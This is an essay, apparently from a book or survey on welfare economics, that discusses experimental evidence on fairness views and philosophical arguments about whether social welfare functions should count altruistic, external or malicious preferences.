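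Suppose Ann invests 60 and it quadruples, while Ben invests 30 and it doubles. The pot holds 300, with 240 from Ann and 60 from Ben. An egalitarian thinks Ann's fair share is half, or 150. A libertarian thinks people are entitled to whatever they produced, by luck or by choice, so Ann should get 240. A meritocrat accepts differences that come from people's choices but not those that come from luck. Ann invested twice as much as Ben, so the meritocrat would give her two thirds of the pot, or 200.

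Almås (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, gives a model of how such views combine with self-interest. Leaving out its term for waste, which is zero here, a person who keeps y out of a pot of X gets utility

V = y − w(y − m)²/2X

where m is what she considers her fair share and w is how much she cares about fairness compared with money. She does best by keeping m + X/w, which is her fair share plus an extra amount that shrinks as w grows.

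Now suppose Ann keeps 240. She could be an egalitarian with a w of about 3.3 who takes 90 more than she thinks fair, a meritocrat with a w of 7.5 who takes 40 more, or a libertarian who cares so much about fairness that she takes nothing extra. The same choice could therefore come from her values, if she is the libertarian, or largely from her taste for money, if she is the egalitarian.

Cappelen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each person with several others, which changes m but not w. They classed 43.5% of their participants as egalitarians, 38.1% as meritocrats and 18.4% as libertarians. In a later experiment with Norwegian and German students, the shares were 22.5%, 42.5% and 35%.

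Those percentages assume that everybody holds one of the three views. Fehr and Charness call this a strong assumption, and it fails for some groups. Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026) found in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?* that about 44% of the MBA students they studied fitted none of the three.

### Choosing for other people

A spectator divides money between two other people and gets none herself, so her choice is a judgment about how they should share it.

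The Fehr–Schmidt function can explain little about such judgments, because in it each person compares only herself with others. Suppose Ann has 9, and 10 units are to go to Ben and Cal. If they get 5 each, Ann is 4 ahead of both. If they get 8 and 2, she is ahead by 1 and 7, which also averages 4. The function therefore makes her indifferent between the two divisions. It would also make her indifferent about which of two strangers poorer than her got Arrow's loaf of bread. Charness and Rabin's model handles these cases better because it includes a concern for the person with the least.

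Almås describes an experiment in which the same people chose in both roles. A representative sample of Norwegian 15-year-olds first acted as spectators for two others, one of whom had earned three times as much as the other. They could leave the earnings alone or make them equal. In a second task, each teenager and an anonymous partner had each earned 50 kroner, and the teenager could divide the 100 kroner in any way. An egalitarian, a meritocrat and a libertarian would all consider 50 each fair. On average, the teenagers gave their partners between 25 and 50 kroner.

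Teenagers from families with low income and education were more likely to choose equality as spectators. When their own money was at stake, however, they were no more or less generous than the others. A researcher who had seen only the second task would have missed this disagreement about fairness, and one who had seen only the first would have expected the teenagers to hand over the full 50. (The tasks involved different earnings, so they do not show how far any one teenager's choice would move if she acquired a stake in the same division.)

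Fehr and Charness warn that spectator experiments can make fairness seem more important than it is, because a selfish person can choose a fair division for two strangers without giving up any money. Fehr, Thomas Epper and Julien Senn found that people who had behaved selfishly with unearned money were also very selfish when others had earned a larger share. This is a good reason not to use spectator judgments to predict how people will vote on their own taxes. It is a weaker reason for a welfare theorist to disregard those judgments, because we usually trust the opinion of someone who has nothing to gain from a dispute.

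### Luck, merit and the limits of utility information

The largest spectator experiment is the one that Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness Across the World*, with more than 65,000 participants in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. Each participant decided whether to redistribute money between two real workers, one of whom had initially received $6 and the other nothing. The experimenters assigned each participant at random to one of three versions:

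- In the luck version, a lottery had decided who got the $6.
- In the merit version, the more productive worker had got it.
- In the costly version, a lottery had decided, and the first worker lost $2 for every $1 that reached the second. An equal split left them with $2 each and destroyed the other $2.

The researchers used a Gini index to measure the inequality that participants left in place. The index here is 0 when both workers get the same amount and 1 when one gets everything. Fehr and Charness report that it was 26 percentage points higher in the merit version than in the luck version. Making redistribution costly raised the index by only about 5 points.

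The averages hide large differences between countries. The merit version raised the index by 50 to 60 points in Canada, Australia and Portugal, but had almost no effect in India and China, where most people left the lottery winner's money alone. Fehr and Charness put the share of libertarians at almost 75% in India and China, and at 10% to 15% in Canada, Australia and Norway. The share of egalitarians varies much less, from 20% to 30% in most countries. According to *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the published study, Almås plans to examine whether religious beliefs help explain the contrast.

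The luck and merit versions offer the same divisions of the same $6, so a rule that depends only on the workers' payoffs must rank those divisions the same way in both versions. A rule that depends only on their well-being must do the same, unless the source of the gap itself makes one of the workers better or worse off. In *Fairness gaps for earnings tax design*, Ooghe, Schokkaert and Serruys (2023) object more generally that welfarism cannot treat an advantage from someone's endowments differently from one that comes from her ambitions.

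A welfarist can reply that hard work is unpleasant, so the productive worker needs more money to reach the same level of well-being. That explains some of the evidence, but probably not much. In the example with 300 in the pot, someone who only wanted Ann and Ben to end up equally well off would refund what each had invested and split the rest equally. Ann would get 165 and Ben 135, which leaves each with 105 after costs. The meritocrat would give Ann 200 and Ben 100.

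Intentions matter as well as effort. Armin Falk and colleagues ran ultimatum games that limited which divisions the proposer could offer. When the alternative was 5 each, 44% of responders refused an offer of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves. When the proposer had no other division to offer, only 18% refused it.

Arrow's framework can accommodate these judgments because the description of a social state can include how people came by their incomes. A person can therefore value a lottery winner's fortune less than an equal fortune that someone earned. The framework excludes these judgments only when a theorist replaces the states with the payoffs or well-being they produce.

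Ooghe and colleagues bring them back in a different way. Their measure of welfare compares what each person has with what they would have in a fair society, and gives more weight to people who fall further short. The theorist has to specify what a fair society would give people, such as the outcome of an untaxed market or one that compensates people for having less productive skills. When Ooghe and colleagues tested their measure on hypothetical tax reforms for single people in Belgium, this choice seemed to matter more than how strongly the measure penalised unfairness. The theorist still makes the choice without asking Belgians which society they consider fair.

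### Are these preferences or reactions to the experiment?

An experiment records only an elicited preference, which is what a person's choice shows in one particular procedure. Sceptics suspect that people share money in experiments because someone is watching, or because an equal split looks like the expected answer.

Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues reported in 1994 that dictators kept more when even the experimenter could not tell what they had chosen. Later researchers suggested that her procedure had made some participants doubt that the recipient existed. Fehr and Charness conclude from other experiments that this kind of anonymity makes little difference. Researchers have also observed generosity and costly refusals even with stakes of up to $10,000.

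Framing is a more serious problem. In one experiment, spectators could move money from the winner of a lottery to the loser. When the experimenters gave more prominence to the option of moving no money, the share of spectators who chose it rose from about 21% to 55%, and the share who divided the money equally fell from 59% to 33%.

An effect that large makes any precise count of egalitarians or libertarians doubtful. In the 60-country study, each participant saw only one version, so the researchers could not classify individuals. They used the share who divided equally in the merit version as the share of egalitarians, and the share who accepted inequality in the luck version as the share of libertarians. Either number could change a lot with the wording of the options.

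The difference between the luck and merit versions is more reliable, because participants in both saw the same options. Pressure to divide equally would increase redistribution in both versions and would not by itself produce a gap between them. Mentioning productivity could hint at the expected answer, but if so, the hint changed participants' choices in Canada and not in India, which suggests that people in the two countries hold different norms.

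There is less evidence on whether people's views are stable over time. The German results in the table above come from the same panel two years apart and are very similar, although individual answers may still have changed. Over longer periods, people's views do change. Almås reports that most Norwegian children in the fifth grade are egalitarians, and that from the seventh grade onwards most are meritocrats. In a randomised trial in the United States, children who had gone to pre-school were more egalitarian than a control group when measured over two years later.

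Upbringing and framing affect many tastes as well as distributive preferences. A person's taste for wine depends on where she grew up, and what she buys depends on how the shop arranges its shelves, yet Bergson's function includes her taste for wine regardless of its origin. These effects therefore don't justify counting only tastes. Instability is a reason to measure distributive preferences more carefully, with several procedures and over several years.

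People with the same standard of fairness can rank tax systems differently if some of them are mistaken about the facts. A meritocrat who thinks the rich mostly got lucky will want more redistribution than one who thinks they earned their money. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, show that errors in weighing evidence can even make a person seem to hold a different standard. A meritocrat who ignores new information about who performed better may divide the money equally, as an egalitarian would. One who forgets how common luck was beforehand may let the winner keep all the money, as a libertarian would.

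People also apply their own standards carelessly. Fehr and Charness describe several experiments in which some workers had much weaker incentives to work hard than others. Most participants still judged merit by what each worker had produced, even when they had credible information that the disadvantaged workers would have done much better on equal terms. A participant who believes that people should not lose out through bad luck has then penalised someone for it, so her choice conflicts with her own standard of fairness. A theorist who wants to count her values has to decide whether to use the choice or the standard.

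## Counting concern for others twice

A theorist who could measure exactly how much people care about one another might still have a reason to leave that concern out of a social welfare function. If the function already includes how well Ben does, then adding his friends' wish that he do well seems to count his welfare twice. Economists and philosophers who disagree about much else have given this reason for excluding preferences about other people. It is a good reason in some cases, but it applies to fewer preferences than its supporters usually claim.

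### Dworkin's swimming pool

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known version of the argument in his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*. He calls a preference personal if it is about which goods and opportunities one enjoys oneself, and external if it is about which ones other people get. The same wish can be either kind, depending on the reason for it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black applicants. The applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one.

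Dworkin thought utilitarianism appeals to people mainly because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight, and that external preferences undermine this equality. Suppose one person wants a swimming pool to swim in, and neighbours who never swim support him. Dworkin says an official who adds the neighbours' support to the swimmer's own wish is engaged in a "form of double counting". Whether people get what they want then depends partly on how much others like them or respect their way of life. Dworkin considered this incompatible with a government's duty to show everyone equal concern and respect, and concluded that utilitarians should count only personal preferences.

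Dworkin's larger aim was to explain why people have rights. Nobody can reliably sort the personal from the external preferences behind a majority vote. So where external preferences are likely to turn the vote against a liberty, such as the freedom to express unpopular views, he wanted to protect that liberty with a right the majority cannot override.

### Dora and Eli

Some arithmetic makes the complaint more precise. Let wⱼ be person j's own welfare, and let aᵢⱼ be the value that person i puts on a unit of j's welfare, compared with a unit of her own. If "utility" means a number that represents a person's full preferences, then

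uᵢ = wᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼwⱼ

where the sum runs over everyone else. When a planner adds up everybody's utility, each person's welfare appears once in her own utility and again, at a discount, in the utility of everyone who cares about her. Her weight in the total is therefore 1 plus all the concern that others have for her.

Suppose that four people each care 0.25 about Dora and nobody cares about Eli. Dora's weight in total utility is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, and Eli's is 1. A planner can give either 6 units of welfare to Dora or 10 to Eli. If she adds up welfare, she chooses Eli. If she adds up utility, she chooses Dora, because other people's concern makes Dora's 6 units count as 12.

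Dislike has the opposite effect. If four neighbours each put a value of −0.25 on Eli's welfare, his weight falls to zero and the planner has no reason to help him. A fifth such neighbour makes his weight negative, so the total rises when Eli suffers. Chang points out that even weak hatred can outweigh the victims' suffering if there are enough persecutors for each victim. This was a reply to the philosopher R.M. Hare, who had argued that no real persecutors hate their victims intensely enough to outweigh the suffering they cause.

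If everyone cares equally about everyone else, counting that concern doesn't change how the sum rule ranks states. If Ann, Ben and Cal each put a value of 0.25 on the welfare of each of the others, everyone's weight becomes 1.5, and the totals for Equal, Unequal and Steep rise from 12, 19 and 21 to 18, 28.5 and 31.5. The ranking also stays the same when the concern isn't mutual, as long as everyone receives the same total amount of it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) treats valuing a preference twice as a moral inconsistency whatever it does to the total. But raising everyone's weight by half favours nobody, so it is hard to see who could complain in this case.

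Equal concern can still change the results of other rules. With a value of 0.6 instead of 0.25, Ben's and Cal's utilities are 13.4 in Unequal and 13.8 in Steep. These are the lowest utilities in each state, so maximin now ranks Steep above Unequal, even though Ben and Cal have only 3 units of welfare each in Steep. Their utilities include their goodwill towards Ann, which makes them appear better off than they are.

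### Minding and concern

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that a planner should add up people's welfare and not their utilities, because otherwise she counts some people's welfare several times. In his example, the first person cares only about his own welfare, and the second puts a value of 0.5 on the first person's welfare:

| State | Welfare (first, second) | Total welfare | Utility (first, second) | Total utility |
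|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2, 7 | 9 | 2, 8 | 10 |
| y | 6, 2 | 8 | 6, 5 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher under x, but total utility is higher under y. Ng thinks it clear that society should choose x, since the welfare total already includes the first person's welfare in full. He compares this to laws against neglecting children, which should ensure that a child's welfare counts as much as the parents'. The parents' love is no reason to count it for more.

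The second person prefers x, which gives her a utility of 8 against 5 for y. Moving to y lowers her welfare by 5 units, but her utility falls by only 3 because she is glad to see the first person gain. The planner who adds up utilities counts only the fall of 3 as her loss and imposes y on her. Whenever the weight she puts on the first person's welfare is between 0.25 and 1.25, her generosity leads the planner to take more from her than she is willing to give.

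But Ng would have planners count some of what people feel about each other. Suppose a lottery will decide which of two women dies. They are alike except that one has no close friends, while the other has many loving relatives who would suffer from her death. Ng says most people would hope that the second woman survives. Her relatives' grief would lower their own welfare, so a planner who includes it counts nothing twice. Ng calls this effect on a person's own welfare "minding". He uses "concerning" for giving weight to another person's welfare beyond any effect on one's own, and he excludes only this kind of altruism.

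Some economists told Ng that the second kind doesn't exist, because anyone who chooses to help others must be happier for having done so. He answered with a thought experiment. The Devil makes you press one of two buttons within two seconds. Button A gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everybody else to hell. Button B gives you 999 trillion units and everybody else a pleasant life. You will remember nothing afterwards, so guilt can't reduce your happiness, and the two seconds are too short for any feelings to matter. You would be happier with A, yet most people would press B, so what they prefer differs from what maximizes their own welfare.

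This distinction improves on Dworkin's. Ng objects that Dworkin, by excluding all external preferences, disregards even the sorrow of a mother whose child has died, which may hurt her more than hunger would. He makes the same complaint about the economists Peter Hammond and John Harsanyi. Harsanyi seems to have held different views at different times. Chang describes an essay in which Harsanyi counted altruistic preferences as personal ones, while noting that most people give more weight to their family and friends than to strangers. If the sum included such preferences, people with large and loving families would have the advantage that Dora has over Eli.

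Ben's humiliation at the gap in Unequal is a case of minding, so it counts on Ng's view. In practice, a planner may find it hard to tell how much of someone's support for a friend reflects her own happiness. Ng accepts that the two effects usually occur together.

### Caring about each other's utility

So far, Dora's friends have cared only about her own welfare. A friend might also want Dora to have whatever else she wants, including good things for the people she loves. Two people who care about each other in this way have utilities that each contain the other:

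u₁ = w₁ + a·u₂

u₂ = w₂ + b·u₁

This looks like an endless regress, but substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = w₁ + a·w₂ + ab·u₁, and so

u₁ = (w₁ + a·w₂) / (1 − ab)

u₂ = (w₂ + b·w₁) / (1 − ab)

Let a and b both be 0.5, and let the first person gain 3 units of welfare. The second person's utility then rises by 1.5, which adds 0.75 to the first person's, which adds 0.375 to the second's, and so on. In total, the first person's utility rises by 4 and the second's by 2, so the planner counts 3 units of welfare as 6.

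With positive concern on both sides, the additions shrink only if ab is less than 1. If each person cared 1.2 about the other, every round would be larger than the one before, and the total would grow without limit. The formulas would then absurdly imply that a gain to either person lowers both utilities. In a larger group, the additions are certain to shrink if each person's concerns for all the others add up to less than 1. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) analyses such groups, including endless sequences of generations, using the theory of matrices whose diagonal entries outweigh the rest.

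For two people, the feedback doesn't change how the sum ranks states, because it multiplies both people's weights by the same factor. The weights stay in the ratio 1 + b to 1 + a, as they would if each person cared only about the other's welfare. With three or more people, a person's weight also depends on who cares about the people who care about them. Suppose Gus cares 0.5 about Fay's utility and Fay cares 0.5 about Hal's. Hal's welfare gets a weight of 1 from his own utility, 0.5 from Fay's and 0.25 from Gus's, even if Gus has never heard of him. Its total weight is 1.75.

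Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, defend this way of describing people. Two friends at dinner may each care about everything that matters to the other, not only about whether the other enjoys the food. Simon and colleagues report that Bell and Keeney had recommended using only the value each person gets from her own outcomes, to avoid double counting and endless comparisons. They show that the equations usually have a solution, which answers the worry about endless comparisons. But the solution doesn't remove the extra weights, so a planner who added up such utilities would still favour Hal. The model is better suited to advising the two friends about where to eat.

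### Counting inequality twice

A planner can also count an objection to inequality twice, once in people's utilities and once in the rule that combines them. The Fehr–Schmidt function subtracts from a person's payoff when they are behind or ahead of others. With this function, Ann, Ben and Cal had utilities of 8, 3 and 3 in Unequal and 4 each in Equal.

One prioritarian rule gives each person a score of −1/u and adds up the scores. A total closer to zero is better. The rule gives strong priority to people who have little, since going from 2 to 3 improves a person's score by 0.17 and going from 8 to 9 improves it by only 0.01. It works only for positive utilities, so it cannot rank Steep, where Ben's and Cal's utilities are −3.

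| Numbers used | Rule | Equal | Unequal | Better state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Sum | 12 | 19 | Unequal |
| Payoffs | Sum of −1/u | −0.75 | −0.51 | Unequal |
| Utilities | Sum | 12 | 14 | Unequal |
| Utilities | Sum of −1/u | −0.75 | −0.79 | Equal |

Equal is the better state only when the planner uses both people's own aversion to inequality and the aversion built into the rule.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the two 3s mean. If the gap makes both Ben and Cal miserable, their lives are going that badly, and a planner who gives priority to the badly off is right to count their misery. She has counted it once, and her rule has given it the same priority as any other hardship. But only Ben is miserable. Cal merely disapproves of the gap, and Equal won only because his disapproval was counted as hardship. Changing his number from 3 back to 5 improves Unequal's score to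 −0.66, and Unequal wins again.

A planner who wants to count Cal's opinion could instead let it influence which rule she uses. If she had chosen an inequality-averse rule because citizens like Cal dislike inequality, also subtracting 2 from his well-being would count his opinion twice.

### Altruism in cost-benefit analysis

Economists face the same problem when they advise governments about roads, hospitals and nature reserves. In cost-benefit analysis, they compare what people would pay for a project with what it costs. Many people would also pay for benefits to others, and the amounts can be large. W. Kip Viscusi and two colleagues asked residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a health risk. On average, they would pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone.

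Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, illustrates the difficulty with two flatmates, Alice and Bob, who can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for a study of her own and $50 for Bob to have a lounge, and Bob would pay $100 for his lounge and $50 for Alice's study. These amounts total $300, more than the extra rent. But if they take the flat and split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and so loses $25. Each also counts half of the other's loss as their own, so each is $37.50 worse off.

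The total of $300 includes Alice's pleasure that Bob has a lounge but leaves out her regret that he has to pay for it. Including that regret makes each dollar of rent count as $1.50 in costs, so the benefits are $300 and the costs are $375. Leaving altruism out of both sides gives $200 in benefits and $250 in costs, which leads to the same decision. Alice and Bob care about each other equally, and about gains as much as losses, so their concern multiplies both sides by 1.5.

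The economist Paul Milgrom therefore argued that analysts should add up only private valuations, meaning what people would pay for their own benefits. Michael Hanemann replied that altruism is as legitimate a motive for valuing something as any other. He is surely right about that, but the example doesn't assume that altruism is illegitimate. Analysts can include Alice's concern for Bob as long as they include all of it.

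Private valuations are enough only if people are what Bergstrom calls pure altruists, whose sympathy for another person follows that person's own view of what is good for him. A pure altruist who cares whether Bob has a lounge also cares what he pays for it. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each want the other to have the lounge but don't care what the other pays. At $125 each, they both get $150 worth of benefit and are better off by their own standards, but an analyst who used only private valuations would have told them not to take the flat. Michael Jones-Lee studied a similar case, in which people care specifically about other people's safety, and Bergstrom reports that he found the right figure to lie between the private valuations and the full altruistic ones.

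Even among pure altruists, the private test can reject projects that would benefit everyone, although whenever the private valuations add up to more than the cost, some way of sharing the cost makes everybody better off. Suppose Alice is so much richer than Bob that she would gladly give him money. A slightly wasteful project that moved money from her to him could please them both, but most of the benefit would come from the gift, which she could make without the project. Bergstrom therefore considers starting points from which no gift would please everyone. Under standard assumptions about preferences and costs, private valuations then correctly show whether society should provide more or less of a public good, but a large project that fails the private test can still make everybody better off.

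These results are about projects that could benefit everyone if the costs were shared suitably. They don't help a planner who must choose between Dora and Eli, because one of them will go without either way.

### One person, one vote

In a 1979 essay reprinted in *Rights* (Nino, 1992), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart denied that Dworkin's examples involve double counting. For Hart, double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. If a swimmer and his neighbour both support the pool, an official who counts both of them counts each person once. Ignoring the neighbour because she doesn't swim would be "undercounting", and just as unfair.

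Hart's political example was England's 1967 reform of its laws against homosexuality. The external preferences of liberal heterosexuals may well have decided the outcome against those of other heterosexuals who opposed the reform. Hart asked how the losing side could complain that Parliament, by counting everyone's opinion, had failed to treat them as equals.

The charge of double counting makes even less sense when the external preference is hostile. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* illustrates Dworkin's rule with a person who wishes to be rich and also wishes somebody else to be poor. The second wish opposes what the other person wants, so it can't be an extra vote for it. Hart concluded that the problem with such preferences must be their content, such as the contempt they express or the liberty they would take away, and not the fact that they concern other people. He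 also doubted that a vote against a minority's liberty always expresses contempt, since it may mean only that the minority has too few supporters so far.

Hart's reply rests on the view that each person has one opinion about each social state, and that it counts once whether she bases it on her income, her friends or her religion. This is clearly true of a vote. If everyone in Dora and Eli's example votes on who gets the extra welfare, Dora's four friends cast four ballots for her, and no friend's ballot counts for more because the friend also cares about herself.

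In a sum of utilities, however, people who care about more things can have more influence. Each of Dora's friends contributes 1 for her own welfare and 0.25 for Dora's, a total of 1.25, while Eli contributes only 1. The planner could correct this by dividing each friend's numbers by 1.25, so that everyone has the same total influence. Each friend would then give a weight of 0.8 to her own welfare and 0.2 to Dora's. The total weight on Dora's welfare would be 1.8, so her 6 units would count as 10.8 and still exceed Eli's 10.

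Everyone now has one vote's worth of influence, as Hart wanted, but Dora's welfare still counts for almost twice as much as Eli's. "Everybody to count for one" can mean that each person's judgment has equal weight or that each person's welfare does. These conflict when some people receive more concern than others. Dworkin's remark about affection and respect identifies a real inequality in how much people's welfare counts, but "double counting" is a poor description of it because dislike can also reduce a person's weight below 1.

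Which kind of equality matters depends on whether the planner is combining what Sen calls interests or judgments. If she is deciding who should get a scarce treatment, Eli can reasonably object that his health counts for less because fewer people love him. If she is combining opinions about a law, as in 1967, he can't object that other citizens formed opinions about matters that didn't affect them. It would be odd to let only the homosexual minority and people with something to lose vote on that law.

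Dworkin later explained that his phrase about double counting was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". His revised argument concerned a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so Dworkin thought they contradict themselves if they stay neutral about a preference for unequal weighting. Chang replies that a utilitarian can believe a political theory is false, try to talk people out of it, and still count the satisfaction they would get from seeing it put into practice. He finds this position awkward, because it makes good policy depend partly on how many people hold bad theories, but not illogical. Dworkin's objection in the revised argument is to what the Nazi wants, so it would apply even if nobody had been counted twice.

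### Preferences that duplicate nothing

Ng's argument assumes that the planner has already counted the welfare of whoever people are concerned about, but often she hasn't. For example, economists ask people what they would pay for a ten percent increase in the number of whooping cranes. If the social welfare function includes only human beings, the cranes can affect the result only through these answers, so leaving the answers out gives the cranes no weight. The same is true of people's concern for foreigners or future generations when the function covers only a country's present population.

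(The survey question has the same flaw as the question about the flat. Bergstrom notes that people may take it to mean what they would give if the cranes depended on them alone, or what tax they would accept for themselves and others like them. Altruistic people are likely to name a much larger amount in the first case.)

Cal's preference for Equal doesn't repeat anyone's claim to welfare either. Suppose the gap didn't distress Ben, so that all three had less welfare in Equal than in Unequal. Concern for Ann's and Ben's welfare would then give Cal no reason to choose Equal, but he would still think Unequal unjust. He objects to how the welfare is shared, and a planner who adds up welfare hasn't taken that into account.

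Ng has no obvious place for such a preference. He attributes every difference between a person's preferences and her welfare to ignorance, concern for the welfare of others or irrationality, and he defines irrationality as whatever the other two don't explain. Cal knows the facts, and his preference doesn't come from concern for anyone's welfare, so it seems to be irrational by this definition. Ng admits that some readers may object to his terminology, but the word isn't the only problem, because he also wants planners to discount irrational preferences. They would then disregard Cal's view of justice because of how Ng defined irrationality, not because they had already counted it.

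## Which preferences to remove, and whether a line can be drawn

Double counting is no reason to ignore Cal's view of justice, but a theorist may have other reasons to exclude some preferences. Chang retells an example of Sen's in which two social states give the same two people the same levels of utility. In one, the government has taxed the richer person to benefit the poorer. In the other, the government lets the poorer person torture the richer one, and the torturer enjoys it enough to be as well off as he would be under the tax. A welfarist must rank the two states equally. Anyone who disagrees needs a rule that excludes the torturer's pleasure but counts the poorer person's gain from the tax.

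Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules, or filters, for deciding which preferences to remove. A filter by content removes a preference because of what it calls for or expresses, such as contempt for somebody. A filter by motive removes a preference based on why the person has it. A filter by object removes a preference because it concerns other people's lives rather than the person's own.

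These filters give different results in a hard case. A town council must decide whether to open new housing on a street to members of an ethnic minority, none of whom live there now. Ida lives on the street and doesn't want them as neighbours. Jack lives across town and objects to living in a segregated town. Both preferences are about where other people live, and each of them will be unhappy if the council decides the other way. Many people would want the council to ignore Ida's preference and count Jack's, but it is hard to find a filter that does this for a good reason and also keeps Cal's preference for Equal.

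### Ill will

Harsanyi proposed filtering preferences by motive in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He starts from preference autonomy, his term for the principle that only a person's own wants can ultimately determine what is good for her. But he counts only her true preferences, which are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. Her manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, may instead be based on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. If Ida opposes the housing because she wrongly believes that it will bring crime, correcting that belief may be enough to remove her objection.

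True preferences can still be vicious, so Harsanyi also excludes those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thinks our moral commitments to others rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi still counts the spiteful person as a member of the moral community, but excludes the hostile part of his personality from it.

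This argument works well against the torturer but less well against envy, because an envious person may not want to hurt anyone. Ben feels humiliated when he passes Ann's house, and a raise might end that feeling without making her worse off. Resentment is an even harder case, because people also use the word for the anger of someone who has suffered an injustice. An observer who thinks Ann deserves her income could easily mistake Cal's objection for envy.

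Economists' measurements don't separate the two. In the Fehr–Schmidt function, α covers every reason for disliking being behind. Suppose a planner treats it as envy and sets it to zero, but keeps β, the dislike of being ahead, because it looks like goodwill. The utilities of Ann, Ben and Cal in Unequal change from (8, 3, 3) to (8, 5, 5), and all three now prefer Unequal to Equal. The planner has kept the objection of the one person who gains most from the gap and thrown out the objections of the two who are behind. (Harsanyi would exclude Cal's conviction anyway, because he keeps moral preferences out of social utility on separate grounds.)

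Harsanyi's filter removes Ida's objection if she despises the minority, but not if she wishes them well and merely feels uneasy among people unlike herself. Chang thinks removing only malicious preferences leaves too much in. He describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed and even more pleased when white people do. The man bears nobody ill will and isn't asserting any political theory, but black people will lose out if enough people share his sympathies and a planner counts them. Chang would therefore also exclude altruism that favours some people over others. Harsanyi later went further and accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences.

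Excluding a malicious preference doesn't remove the distress that goes with it. If the council opens the housing, Ida may be miserable for years. The philosopher Bernard Williams asked whether a utilitarian should count the unpleasant feelings of prejudiced people at all. On Ng's view, her misery seems to count as "minding", for the same reason that Ben's does. Sen and Williams report the economist James Mirrlees's suggestion that a planner could ignore some distress about other people's conduct when the sufferer could simply decide not to be unhappy. Ida probably can't do that, since few people have that much control over their feelings.

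### Laundering and equal worth

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin 2010, first published in 1986) defends filters more generally. Goodin thinks utilitarianism's critics give up on preferences too quickly when some turn out to be vicious. Theorists usually record only how a person ranks the options. If they also asked why she ranks them that way and what else she wants, they might find reasons to disregard a preference while still holding that social choices should respect what people want. For example, the decision to aggregate everyone's preferences may itself restrict which preferences we can consistently count.

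Goodin also argues that people have to launder some of their own preferences when they take part in collective decisions. Ida may be too embarrassed to tell the council what she really wants, while Jack and Cal can state their reasons openly. But Ida may complain about parking instead, and then the council hears her objection without learning the real reason for it.

Dworkin's revised argument, that utilitarians can't consistently count a Nazi's preference, also relies on what aggregation commits us to. Chang observes that the argument would exclude every political theory that competes with utilitarianism, including Rawls's theory of justice. It would also exclude Cal's preference for Equal, even though that preference treats everyone alike.

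The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested a narrower filter, which removes external preferences only when they deny that people have equal worth. It keeps Cal's and Jack's preferences and removes Ida's if she thinks the minority are inferior. But another legal scholar, Larry Alexander, points out that people can hold discriminatory moral views without believing in unequal worth. Someone may think that certain jobs are wrong for women and others wrong for men, and still consider the sexes equally valuable. Ida might say that both groups are equally good and ought to live apart. Alexander still calls moral preferences of this kind intrinsically immoral, but his reason can't be that they deny equal worth.

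### Preferences and a person's own good

Some philosophers exclude certain preferences because they think satisfying them doesn't make the person's life go better, not because they find anything wrong with the preferences. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, discusses an example from Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again and Parfit never finds out. It would be odd to say that Parfit's life has gone better as a result.

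A defender of preference theories could say that the recovery benefits Parfit only if he learns of it. Adler replies that if Parfit wanted the recovery for moral reasons, knowing about it still wouldn't obviously benefit him. Requiring him to feel happy about it would exclude too much in other cases, since a spouse's fidelity can be good for someone who never has any particular feeling about it.

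In the early 1980s, the philosopher Mark Overvold proposed filtering desires by what they are about. He worried that if whatever people most want is best for them, nobody can knowingly sacrifice their own interests. He therefore counted toward a person's welfare only desires for states of affairs that can hold at a given time only if the person exists then. Parfit's wish that the stranger recover fails this test, because the stranger could recover even if Parfit didn't exist.

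On a literal reading, though, the result depends on how we describe the desire. "That the town be unsegregated" fails, but "that I live in an unsegregated town" passes, and so does Ida's wish to live on a street without the minority. Cal's preference fails if he wants incomes to be equal and passes if he wants to live among equals, although he would choose the same state either way.

Adler shows that people can also rank their own circumstances for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. If five people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, a completely impartial person might not care which of the five she is, because the distribution is the same either way. Yet being the poorest is still worse for her than being the richest. Adler therefore treats a preference as a guide to someone's well-being if she would have it purely out of concern for herself,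 which he calls "self-sympathy" or self-interest.

This test counts Ben's humiliation but not Cal's conviction, and it can also favour Ida over Jack. If new neighbours would make Ida uneasy every day, she has a self-interested reason to keep them out. If Jack objects to segregation on principle and it doesn't affect him personally, we learn nothing about his well-being from his preference.

Adler doesn't conclude that Cal's conviction is worthless. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) discusses theories on which moral facts depend on what suitably idealised advisors would prefer. Adler suggests that preferences that ground well-being have to be self-interested, while the advisors' moral preferences have to be impartial. Cal and Jack could well pass the impartiality test, but Ida would fail it.

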